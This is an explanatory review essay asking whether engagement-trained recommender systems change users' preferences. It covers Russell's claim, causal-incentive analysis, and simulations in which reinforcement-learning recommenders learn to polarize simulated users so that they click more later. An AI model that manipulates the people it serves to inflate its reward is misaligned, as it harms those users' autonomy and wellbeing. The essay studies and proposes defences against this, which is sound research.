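# Do recommender systems reshape user preferences to make them easier to satisfy?

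## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as a changed preference?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on a service such as YouTube, Spotify, Facebook or Amazon. Companies train most of these systems to predict or increase engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Some writers on AI risk argue that the systems succeed partly by changing the people who use them. The usual source is a passage in the opening chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

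Russell writes that social-media algorithms typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. In his view, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they already like to click on. A service can feed a more predictable user items that she will probably click, and so earn more from her. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably than others, so an algorithm can raise click-through by making people extreme. He allows that some articles may appeal only to die-hard centrists, but has trouble imagining them. He lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences.

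The passage in *Human Compatible* offers no data, and its one endnote (p. 299) makes the claim conditional on how the algorithm works. According to the note, simple supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples of what people clicked, may not have the effect unless a company also uses A/B testing, running rival versions on different users and keeping the one that performs best. Bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options and tracking which ones succeed, and reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize accumulated reward, will have the effect if they work from some representation of the user's state or history.

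Later writing didn't always keep the condition. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a technical paper that takes up Russell's worry, said only that a content-selecting algorithm "may have" an incentive to control user opinion. By October 2021, Russell himself was describing the manipulation of users as already under way, in an interview reported in *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’* (Davis, 2021). In a video interview for the World Economic Forum (2022), he argued that enough small nudges, many times a day, can greatly change someone's beliefs, preferences and opinions. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warned of a runaway feedback loop that alters what users prefer, and cited a simulation as support. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) made the strongest claim, that policies that exploit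 changes in preference are "bound to arise" as services optimize for long-term engagement.

Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted Russell's claim that a sophisticated enough system would make its users more predictable, but doubted that existing systems did. On this view, making a person more predictable is hard, and any gain to an algorithm from doing so would be indistinguishable from noise and tiny compared with the gain from showing people things they already want to click.

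### How a recommender works

Whether that doubt is fair depends partly on how recommender systems work. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the usual sequence on a large platform. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A quick, lightweight computation then picks candidates from a pool that can contain billions of items. A slower model scores every candidate for this user at this moment, and the scores set the order. Finally, the platform reshuffles some items, for instance so that one source doesn't fill the whole screen.

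The scoring step matters most here. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan pieced together the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018. For each post, a model predicts the probability of each type of engagement, such as a like, comment or reshare. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that staff set by hand, adds up the results, and adjusts the total for how close the user is to the poster. If a like had a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment would score 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, beating a post with a 15% chance of a like and no chance of a comment. YouTube ranks by expected watch time instead. Until 2012 it ranked by click-through, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails.

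The predictions are based mostly on behaviour, especially how similar people responded to similar items. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves a record of responses to more than half a million videos. The service logs each new response and the company retrains the model on the log, creating a feedback loop in which recommendations shape the behaviour used to train the next ones.

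A myopic recommender picks the item with the best expected immediate response and ignores later effects. A long-horizon recommender learns, usually by reinforcement learning, to maximize total engagement over many future steps. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes myopic systems as the traditional kind and long-horizon training as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. The difference matters because a myopic system isn't rewarded for making a user more likely to click later.

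### Four claims in one

Russell's argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. An incentive exists: changing some users would raise the number that the company trained the system to raise.
2. Deployed systems act on that incentive, choosing some items because of the change they bring about in the user.
3. People's tastes or attitudes really do change as a result.
4. The changed people are easier to predict or to satisfy.

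None of these follows automatically from the one before. A system can have an incentive to change preferences but be too crude to find it. This is roughly Freitas-Groff's position, which accepts that the incentive exists in principle but holds that noise drowns it out in practice. Tastes can also change when no system has any incentive to change them. A commenter replying to Freitas-Groff offered a rival explanation, in which people already click on extreme political content, so a click-maximizing algorithm shows it to them, and they become more radical as a by-product. The user ends up with the same views under either explanation, but under the commenter's, the system would behave identically even if users' preferences could not change.

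The same commenter suggested an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations. The algorithm would choose between an item that people are very likely to click and one that fewer people will click but that polarizes those who do. If it chose the polarizing item, it would be giving up immediate clicks, presumably to change the user for later. Choosing the other item would show no sign of what Russell describes. The commenter guessed that training would favour extreme content even if it made users no more predictable, because such content gets clicks in the short term anyway. Nothing in Russell's passage rules out that guess.

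### Predictable, easy to satisfy, extreme

Russell moves within three sentences from predictable users, to users who will probably click, to users with extreme politics. A person can acquire any one of these properties without the others.

Maya, a hypothetical viewer, clicks on one in ten of the videos a service shows her, with no pattern that anyone can find. A forecaster who predicts "no click" every time will be right 90% of the time. Over a year she grows curious about nearly everything and starts clicking on five in ten, still with no pattern. Her politics haven't changed, but she has become far easier to satisfy, since the service gets five times as many clicks from her. She is also much harder to predict, because no forecaster can now do better than a coin toss.

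Now suppose Maya instead loses interest in everything except repairing old sewing machines, a subject on which the service gets two new videos a month. Her clicks become very easy to predict because she clicks on almost nothing, but that also makes her nearly worthless to the service. Or suppose she moves to the far edge of politics and reads both her own side's press and the other side's in unpredictable bursts of anger. Her views are more extreme, but the service can't predict her next click any better than before.

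So predictability benefits the service only when the predictable behaviour is a click on something it has available. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, described the incentive better in 2022 as shifting preferences so that they are "easier to satisfy", for example towards subjects with plenty of content. The distinction between being predictable and being easy to satisfy also affects how to read platforms' engagement figures. Narayanan reports that on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and with a little over 5% on TikTok, and explains this by saying that people are not very predictable. That may well be right, but the rate alone can't show it, because a model could predict a user's indifference very accurately and still get a click rate of 1%.

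Whether people with more extreme views are more predictable, as Russell assumes, is also an empirical question, and some of the evidence casts doubt on it. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) point to findings that strong partisans seem more likely than moderates to engage with the other side's content. In one study they quote, visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo! News to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. These findings don't refute Russell, since people who read the other side's content in order to be angry may do so very predictably, but they do mean that the link has to be measured.

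### A listener meets jazz

To test the claim, a preference can be defined as what a person would choose or rate highly from a fixed set of options with the same information. Both are held fixed because a change in either could change what the person chooses without changing their preferences.

Lena listens mostly to guitar bands. Her streaming service starts putting jazz in her weekly playlist, and six months later jazz makes up 30% of what she plays. Has her taste changed?

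Exposure is what the service puts in Lena's playlist, whether or not she plays it. The 30% measures consumption, which is what she plays. Exposure alone can raise consumption. If Lena presses play and goes off to cook dinner, she will hear whatever is on the list. In Carroll and colleagues' formal model, a user at time *t* has preferences *u*, sees a slate of items *s*, and picks an item *x* with probability P(*x* | *s*, *u*). Because the pick depends on both the slate and the preferences, a new slate can produce new picks from a person whose preferences haven't changed. Researchers can't observe *u* directly, so they have to infer it from the picks, which requires an assumption about how people choose.

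Platforms tend to assume, more simply, that what people do shows what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, think this basic assumption of the business is mistaken, and note that many users seem to regret the time they spend on these services. Lena might play three hours of jazz a day but say she wishes she didn't.

Even if she enjoys it, her taste may not have changed. Perhaps she always loved long instrumental passages and didn't know that jazz was full of them. In that case, she would have liked the same records just as much if a friend had played them for her two years ago, and the playlist only gave her information. Freitas-Groff makes the same distinction with a YouTube viewer who discovers a new channel and then predictably watches more of it. Her listening could also change because of supply. If the service licenses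 a jazz label's back catalogue, or more musicians start recording the sort of thing Lena already liked, she will listen to more jazz without any change in her preferences.

Beliefs can also change without preferences changing. Lena may come to think that jazz is the most important American music of the last century, or that all her friends listen to it, without enjoying it any more than she used to. This distinction hardly matters for music but is very important in politics, because a feed may change what someone thinks is happening in the country, or how warmly they feel toward the other party, without changing what they want the country to be.

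A better test would have Lena rate the same twenty tracks, some of them jazz, before the playlist changes and again six months after. She would hear each track in full both times, without artist names. If she rates the jazz tracks higher the second time, her preferences have shifted. To show that the recommender caused the shift, researchers would also need similar listeners whom the service had randomly assigned to get no extra jazz. People's tastes change anyway, with age or a new partner, so only the difference between the groups can be attributed to the recommender. It would be weaker evidence if Lena searched for jazz unprompted or kept playing it after the recommendations stopped, because she might have already liked jazz and only learned which artists to search for.

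The line between taste and information isn't always clear. Ozzie Gooen, another commenter on Freitas-Groff's post, thought the distinction was thin and asked which side a disagreement over abortion would fall on. Lena's case can be hard to classify too, because months of listening to jazz may teach her to hear things in it that she used to miss. By the rating test, this counts as a change of taste, since the tracks and labels are the same in both sessions and only Lena is different, but someone else could reasonably call it learning.

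Russell's own standard is at least as strict. Later in *Human Compatible* he explains preference by imagining a person who watches two films, each showing in full detail a life she might lead, and who can then say which she prefers. This viewer already has all the information, so by this standard a feed that only tells people about things they turn out to enjoy has not changed their preferences. His sentence about social media is therefore a much bolder claim, that algorithms have changed what people would choose if they had full information.

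In 2022, three years after the book, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Their own experiments used simulated users. In 2023, Stray and colleagues reviewed research on what people engage with, what a recommender shows them and what they think. They judged that each of these probably affects the next in a loop, often weakly and only in some settings. The best studies of real recommenders that they knew of covered one or two of the three links, and the one they cited that modelled the whole loop used a simulation.

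## When does a recommender gain by changing its users?

Suppose a service recommends one video per round to a user, Omar, and counts his clicks. If it keeps recommending a varied mix, he averages 0.5 clicks per round. If it recommends only chess videos, he averages just 0.3 clicks per round for the first three rounds, because he is lukewarm about chess. By then he has acquired a taste for it, and his average rises to 0.7 for every later round.

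Over 10 rounds, varied content gets 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks. Pushing chess gets 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 clicks during the push and 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 afterwards, or 5.8 in total. The push gets 0.2 fewer clicks than varied content in each of the first three rounds and 0.2 more in each later one, so it catches up at round 6 and is ahead only after that.

| Rounds | Varied content | Pushing chess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
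| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

A myopic recommender never starts pushing chess. It compares 0.3 with 0.5, picks the varied mix, and faces the same comparison in the next round. A long-horizon recommender may start, depending on how much it weights the future. Reinforcement learning usually sets this weight with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that each round counts γ times as much as the one before. A myopic recommender has γ = 0. With no end date, pushing chess is better if 0.3(1 − γ³) + 0.7γ³ is more than 0.5, which requires γ above about 0.79.

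The gain also depends on how long the taste lasts. If Omar tired of chess after three rounds at 0.7, the service would only just recover what it had lost.

### Where the extra clicks come from

One reason a service could gain by changing a user's interests is that it has more content on some subjects than others. A service with ten thousand chess videos and forty on bookbinding will run out of good recommendations much sooner for a bookbinder than for a chess player. Carroll and colleagues add that strong tastes can yield more engagement than mild ones, so a service may also gain by turning someone who quite likes chess into an enthusiast.

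A narrow taste is also easier to predict. Suppose a user wants football on half her visits and cookery on the other half, and the service can't tell from her history which she wants today. She clicks at a rate of 0.7 when the service guesses right and 0.3 when it guesses wrong, so the service averages 0.5. If she loses interest in cookery and always wants football, the average rises to 0.7, although she likes football no more than before. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) make the general point in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The second is an example of what they call auto-induced distributional shift.

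A recommender that plans for the long term can outperform a myopic one, which considers only the next round, without changing anyone's tastes. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, whose tastes are fixed, and two categories of content. The first type likes category A with probability 0.95, and the second type with probability 0.1. For category B, the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.81. Users leave after a recommendation they dislike. A myopic system always recommends B, which pleases 80% of users in the next round, and it averages about 4 successful recommendations per user. Always recommending A averages about 9.55, because the first type of user stays much longer, even though 90% of the second type leave after the first recommendation.

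Engagement gains from long-horizon training don't by themselves show that users have changed. *RecoMind* (2025) reports that a reinforcement-learning system on a video platform produced 15.81% more long watches (at least ten seconds) than a greedy one-step policy, in a test on 40 million users. The system optimized behaviour within a single session, so better sequencing could easily account for the gain.

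Platforms use both kinds of system. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) notes that companies often optimize recommenders for short-term measures of success, but it also describes a Spotify model that predicts how many days out of the next 60 a listener will return to an item. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest describe a broader shift in the field towards long-term engagement and retention in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), though they still find reinforcement learning difficult to deploy.

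### The path through the user

We can use a causal influence diagram to look for an incentive to change users without knowing the click rates. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses content recommendation as a running example. Its diagram has a decision node (which posts to show), a utility node (clicks) and ordinary nodes for everything else, including the user's opinions before and after seeing the posts. Arrows into the decision node show what the system knows when it chooses, and all other arrows show that one thing directly affects another.

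Everitt and colleagues say a system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if letting its decision affect X separately from everything else it affects would change its expected utility from what the best policy achieves. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some decision d such that E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U], given what the system knows when it decides. Here X_d is the value X would have taken under d, and U_{X_d} is the utility with X set to that value and the rest left alone.

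For Omar, this means keeping the ten chess recommendations but giving him the tastes he would have had if his recommendations had been varied. His click rate would stay at 0.3 and the total would fall from 5.8 to 3.0, so the plan works only because it changes his tastes.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. For a long-horizon recommender the path is

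recommendation → user's tastes or opinions → later clicks.

If the service trains only on the immediate click, later clicks no longer count as utility, and this path disappears. The test also separates what would be useful to control from what the system can control. Omar's tastes before he joined affect his clicks, but no recommendation can change them, so there is no control incentive on them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) draw a version of the diagram for reinforcement learning, with the user's interests as a hidden variable, and call exploiting the path through that variable "user tampering".

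The path test shows only that an incentive is possible for some set of numbers, not how strong it is. Omar's diagram is the same for five rounds as for ten, but pushing chess benefits the recommender only when there are ten. An incentive alone isn't manipulation, either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats it as one of four factors to consider, along with intent, covertness and harm.

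### Taking away the credit

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. The system then gains nothing by changing the user. They add that the model must predict what the original user would have clicked, excluding any effect of earlier posts.

That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Discovering Agents* that companies commonly fit such models to past click data. Those clicks came from people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced. If people responded to influence differently, the data would differ, which would change the model's predictions and therefore the recommendations. So the system would still be adapting to how people can be influenced, even though the original diagram appeared to rule this out.

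Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize the remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm, as might be true of political beliefs. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on reward, except those that run through the delicate part. To compute it, the designer works out how the delicate part would have evolved under some default behaviour and scores each action as if that had happened. The default could be a trusted policy, a rule for how tastes usually drift, or the user's tastes at the start.

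When scored by Omar's initial tastes, ten chess videos get 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 and varied content gets 5.0, so pushing chess now loses over any number of rounds. If Omar takes up chess because his sister plays, the system can still recommend it to him by taking his new taste as the starting point. An objective that tries to keep his tastes constant would instead give the system a reason to steer him away from chess.

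Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The method slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because the simulated users were designed to grow more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change users therefore makes them safe only if the side effects of ordinary recommending, which can include narrower tastes, are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and consider it hard to prove.

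There are practical obstacles too. Beyond a single step, no experiment can isolate a path-specific effect without further assumptions, since Omar can't both watch the chess videos and be unaffected by them. The designer also has to choose the causal graph and find some way to measure people's beliefs. Deciding which parts of a person are delicate is a moral question. The simulation treats preferences as delicate but not loyalty to the service, and another designer could reasonably count building loyalty as manipulation.

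### Is the gain too small to find?

All this shows that an incentive can exist, which Freitas-Groff never disputed. He doubted whether the gain from changing users could stand out from noise and from the larger gain of matching their present tastes. In a later comment, he argued that changing someone's preferences probably takes many videos, so an algorithm would have to recommend them one after another. The clicks on those videos should affect its reward far more than any later change in the viewer's behaviour.

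Omar's example favors the view that recommenders gain by changing their users, because three videos are enough to change him permanently. If it took 300, the service would lose 300 × 0.2 = 60 clicks while changing him and wouldn't break even until round 600. If people are that hard to change, most systems will never find the strategy, and most users will have left before the service makes up the loss.

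Changing users' tastes can give a recommender a competitive advantage even when matching them adds far more clicks. Suppose random videos would get Omar's service 0.1 clicks a round. Over ten rounds, matching his tastes adds 4.0 clicks, and changing them adds only 0.8 more. But once competing systems all match tastes about equally well, the 0.8 can decide which one wins. Matching will account for most of the improvement early in a recommender's development, while large, easy gains remain, and for less of it once they run out.

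A gain that noise hides in one user's clicks can show up in an average over many users. If each of Omar's clicks is like an independent coin toss, his ten-round total has a standard deviation of about 1.6 clicks, which easily hides a gain of 0.8. Averaged over about 30 users on each version, the gain would be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. A gain a hundred times smaller would need about 300,000 users on each version. Real people differ from one another more than coins do, so a real test would need more users, but large platforms have plenty. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest with around 12 million people in each group. Under the coin-toss assumption, a test that size could detect a difference of about 0.0013 clicks per user over ten rounds.

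Companies do act on differences this small. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a reinforcement-learning system raised weekly retention by 0.021% on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, and calls even 0.02% highly significant at that scale.

Noise is a much bigger problem for a system trying to work out which recommendation changed which person. Wang and colleagues describe return visits as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to earlier recommendations. They tried to predict from a day's behaviour which barely active Pinterest users would become regulars. Given one user who did and one who didn't, their model ranked the pair correctly about 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A system that has to plan a change in a particular user's tastes must learn from signals about that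 weak. Freitas-Groff's objection is therefore strong when a system has to plan such changes, but much weaker when a company only has to compare two finished systems and keep the better one.

### Influence that no model plans

The best reply to him uses that comparison. In a simple version of it, a commenter on Freitas-Groff's post argued that the deployed model is whichever one did best in training, so if changing users helps a model do well, it doesn't matter whether the model intends to change them.

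Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training. For a myopic recommender, the incentive to change users can be present but hidden. They then add an outer loop to training, which runs many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. In a small prediction task without users, one kind of wrong answer made the next round's problem easier. Learners didn't take this shortcut under ordinary training, but adding the outer loop could lead them to take it.

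A/B testing can work as an outer loop of this kind. Suppose Omar's service tests two myopic recommenders, neither of which forecasts anything beyond the next click. Version A works as before. Version B opens with three videos on one topic, because an engineer thought this would help the model learn people's tastes faster. After three chess videos, chess gets 0.7 clicks per round and the varied mix gets 0.5, so version B keeps showing chess to maximize the next click. A myopic system never starts the push itself, but it will continue one that began by accident. At round 10 version B has 5.8 clicks to version A's 5.0, and the company launches it.

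Retraining then helps preserve the result. The next model learns from the logs of people who now like chess, and it treats that taste like any other. Further tests can add more small changes of the same sort, each chosen only because it raised a metric. A frozen recommender may not be an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, but the process that trains and selects recommenders is. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. For comparison, a thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

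However, the reply holds only if the competing versions differ in how much they change people, those differences carry over from one generation to the next, and the company measures for long enough. Version B gets 2.3 clicks in a five-round test, against 2.5 for the competing version, so a company that stopped there would reject it.

Real tests are often short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months, and extrapolate the results to the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The workshop participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time.

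This counts fairly strongly against the selection story. If changes that lose at first rarely win later, influence that loses clicks at first, like the chess push, will seldom be adopted. Influence with no initial loss will be adopted, but the immediate clicks are enough to explain why, and the change in the user may be a by-product. The exceptions aren't negligible, since a 5% rate of disagreement would affect 500 decisions at a company running 10,000 tests a year, though nobody has shown that Netflix's rate holds elsewhere.

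The choice of metric can also lead a short test to favor the version that influences users. If the company compares click rates at the end of the test instead of total clicks, version B wins any test that lasts at least four rounds. Sigerson and colleagues mention one platform that discards the first few days of data because novelty distorts them. This is sensible, but in Omar's case it would remove exactly the rounds in which the push reduces clicks.

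Continual retraining can also weaken the selection explanation it is supposed to support. Sigerson and colleagues point out that some models train on data from both arms of a test while the test is running. Version A may then learn from people whom version B has changed, and the difference between the two versions may shrink before anyone measures it.

Finally, the long-run gain has to come from changed preferences, and the known cases of an early loss turning into a gain suggest other causes. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook limited its notifications to relevant ones, time spent fell, then rose above the control group's after a year. Both cases follow the same pattern as the chess push, but the gains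 came from showing people less junk. Facebook's users may have come to like the service more, or they may have learned that a notification was now worth opening. The company would have had the same reason to keep the change either way.

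## Do simulated recommenders learn to change simulated users?

Researchers can't observe users' tastes on a real platform, so they can't check directly whether a gain in clicks came from a change in taste. In a simulation, they set the users' tastes themselves and can measure them after every recommendation. Three studies from the early 2020s used simulations to test whether a system trained only to predict or collect engagement would change its users. It did in all three, although the simulated users and training methods differed a lot.

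### Selection finds the shortcut

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A news recommender can cause one by driving away some readers, so that those who remain click more predictably, or by changing what the same readers click on. Only the second is a preference shift.

To see which training methods reveal an incentive to cause such shifts, they built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should follow any incentive its training reveals. Each task has an intended way to do well and a shortcut that makes the next round easier, and a learner fails if it takes the shortcut.

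In the prediction task, the learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one removes all the randomness from the other in the next round. This guess raises the current round's expected penalty by at least 0.25 and lowers the next round's by the other number's entire variance.

The other task is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

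| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With the discount factor at zero, the learner should ignore the next round and defect.

Under ordinary training, learners almost never took the shortcut in either task. They often did once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, the outer loop that replaces the worst-performing learners with copies of the best. Failures were most common with large populations and frequent copying. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates and does well, and copying then spreads it.

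Part of the explanation is that the outer loop scores learners at the end of an interval, after their earlier moves have taken effect. But learners also failed when the interval was a single round, so timing can't be the only cause. Krueger and colleagues think the outer loop also picks up a correlation between cooperating and scoring well, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a round ago and so tends to be in the better state. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, sometimes picked up the same correlation without an outer loop. With the discount factor at zero, and a starting point chosen to make failure possible, 10 of 30 runs ended up mostly cooperating. Setting a system to ignore the future therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave myopically.

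Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, and a small neural network chooses the article it predicts she is most likely to click. Her type then becomes more or less likely to return, by 0.03 times its interest in that article. Its interest in the article's topic also rises by 0.003, and the program then rescales all its interests. Users' interests therefore change whatever the recommender does, and Krueger and colleagues stress that this is true "by construction". They wanted to know whether the outer loop would make the changes larger.

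Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it, and both their audience and its interests changed faster. A single type of user typically took over the audience within a few hundred steps. Because greater accuracy might itself cause more change, the experiment also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Recommenders with population-based training caused less change than the others when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. This suggests that only fairly strong recommenders can improve their accuracy by changing their users.

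The pattern held only if the audience began roughly evenly mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests. The second condition weakens the result's support for Russell, since much of the gain may have come from losing unpredictable users instead of changing them.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves the learners between them every round. A learner that gives up reward now leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours doing so. In the unit tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level, though with ten learners and copying after every round, cooperation still reached 20%. In the news simulation, it didn't noticeably reduce the drift. The copies develop different audiences in that simulation, so the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for the next.

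### Polarize first, please later

Kasirzadeh and Evans, in work first posted in 2021, tested a recommender that planned ahead, unlike the ones in that simulation. They call user tampering "learnable" if a system could raise its expected reward by changing the user's preferences. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition separates Russell's explanation from the rival one that Freitas-Groff's commenter offered.

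The recommender offers a simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user consists of three click probabilities, one for each type of source. These start at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the "strong left" user, and at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for the centrist. There are also a moderate left user and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each type of source and how many of those the user clicked. It earns one point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999.

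Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing post, the program multiplies her probability of clicking left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. The probability can't exceed 0.75. When a right-wing user gets a left-wing post, the program changes his probability of clicking right-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't change.

This rule can strongly favour polarizing people. Suppose the factor is always 1.2. Thirty left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks from the strong-left user. Four right-wing posts would get only 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 clicks, but they would raise her left-wing click rate to the cap of 0.75. The remaining 26 posts, all left-wing, would then get 26 × 0.75 = 19.5 clicks, for a total of 19.9.

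The agent learned a policy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the users' politics. In the second quarter it recommended mainly right-wing posts, despite their low click rate. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which the users now clicked far more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly showed centrist posts to the centrist user. It used the same three phases on new users whose starting probabilities had not appeared in training.

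Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition calls for a comparison with a second agent trained on users who never change, but they didn't train one. The simulated centrist user is a partial substitute, because the agent dropped the strategy for that user, the only one on whom it couldn't work.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the agent with a crude policy that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has the best click rate so far. The two earned similar rewards, which Kasirzadeh and Evans find worrying because training kept converging on deliberate polarization when it wasn't needed to do about as well. But ten random posts include about three from the other side, and at a factor of 1.2 per post, three raise the strong-left user's rate from 0.4 to 0.69. The crude policy may therefore have scored well because it polarized people by accident. If so,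 the comparison doesn't show what a harmless policy would have earned.

A different rule for how opinions change gives a different result. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* puts each user's belief on a scale from −1 to 1. Content close to the belief pulls it closer, and content far from it pushes it away. Over up to 500 recommendations, an agent that earned points for clicks and lost a point if the user left shifted beliefs only a little on average. Users clustered around one point on the left and one on the right, but fewer held extreme views at the end than at the start. A second agent, which earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right content, drove most users to the extremes.

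The difference probably comes from how clicks are simulated. In the thesis, the chance of a click depends on how far the content is from the user's belief, so a partisan is hardly easier to satisfy than a moderate. The polarizing agent's click rate was 0.59, compared with 0.60 for the agent rewarded for all clicks. A recommender that can change users gains clicks by doing so only if some tastes yield more clicks than others.

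### Forecasting the shift and penalizing it

Carroll and colleagues wanted to identify such policies before a company deploys them. That requires predicting how users' tastes would change under an untried recommender and measuring which changes are suspicious.

Their simulated users have tastes that point in some direction on a circle, and so do the items. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. A user with taste *u* facing a slate *s* picks item *x* with probability proportional to

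P(*s* = *x*) · exp(β · *x*ᵀ*u*),

so she tends to pick what is common on the slate and what suits her. The larger β is, the more reliably she picks what suits her. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the taste itself, with a low peak of 1 at 80° and a high peak of 4 at 270°. Users start around 130°. Reliable choosers bring in more engagement, so a recommender gains by moving people to 270°, where they are most predictable. This is Russell's hypothesis, written into the simulation as a premise.

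The users' tastes change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users drift towards tastes that they expect to be convenient, and they expect future slates to resemble the kind of item that dominates the current one. A recommender that fills a slate with one kind of item therefore makes that kind seem convenient to like.

A company can't see *u*, so it has to make the forecast from logs of slates and picks. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over her current tastes. The choice formula turns this into a prediction of her next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the actual picks. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program runs it to get a slate, draws a simulated pick from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected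 path of her tastes. With 7,500 training histories of ten steps each, the network estimated tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules.

Suspicious shifts are those that take users far from some "safe" path of tastes. For a recommender π, the distance is

D = Σₜ E[ *x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜ − *x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜ(safe) ],

where *x*ₜ is the item the user picks at step *t* under π, *u*ₜ is her taste at that step under π, and *u*ₜ(safe) is the taste she would have had on the safe path. The formula takes what she actually picked and subtracts its value to her safe self from its value to her present self. If a user who started at 130° now has a taste at 270° and picks an item there, the item is worth 1 to her now. It would have been worth cos 140° = −0.77 to her original self, so the step adds 1.77 to the distance. Carroll and colleagues used two safe paths, one in which tastes stay as they began and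 one in which they drift as they would under a random recommender. Whether that drift deserves the name "natural", which they give it, is a separate question.

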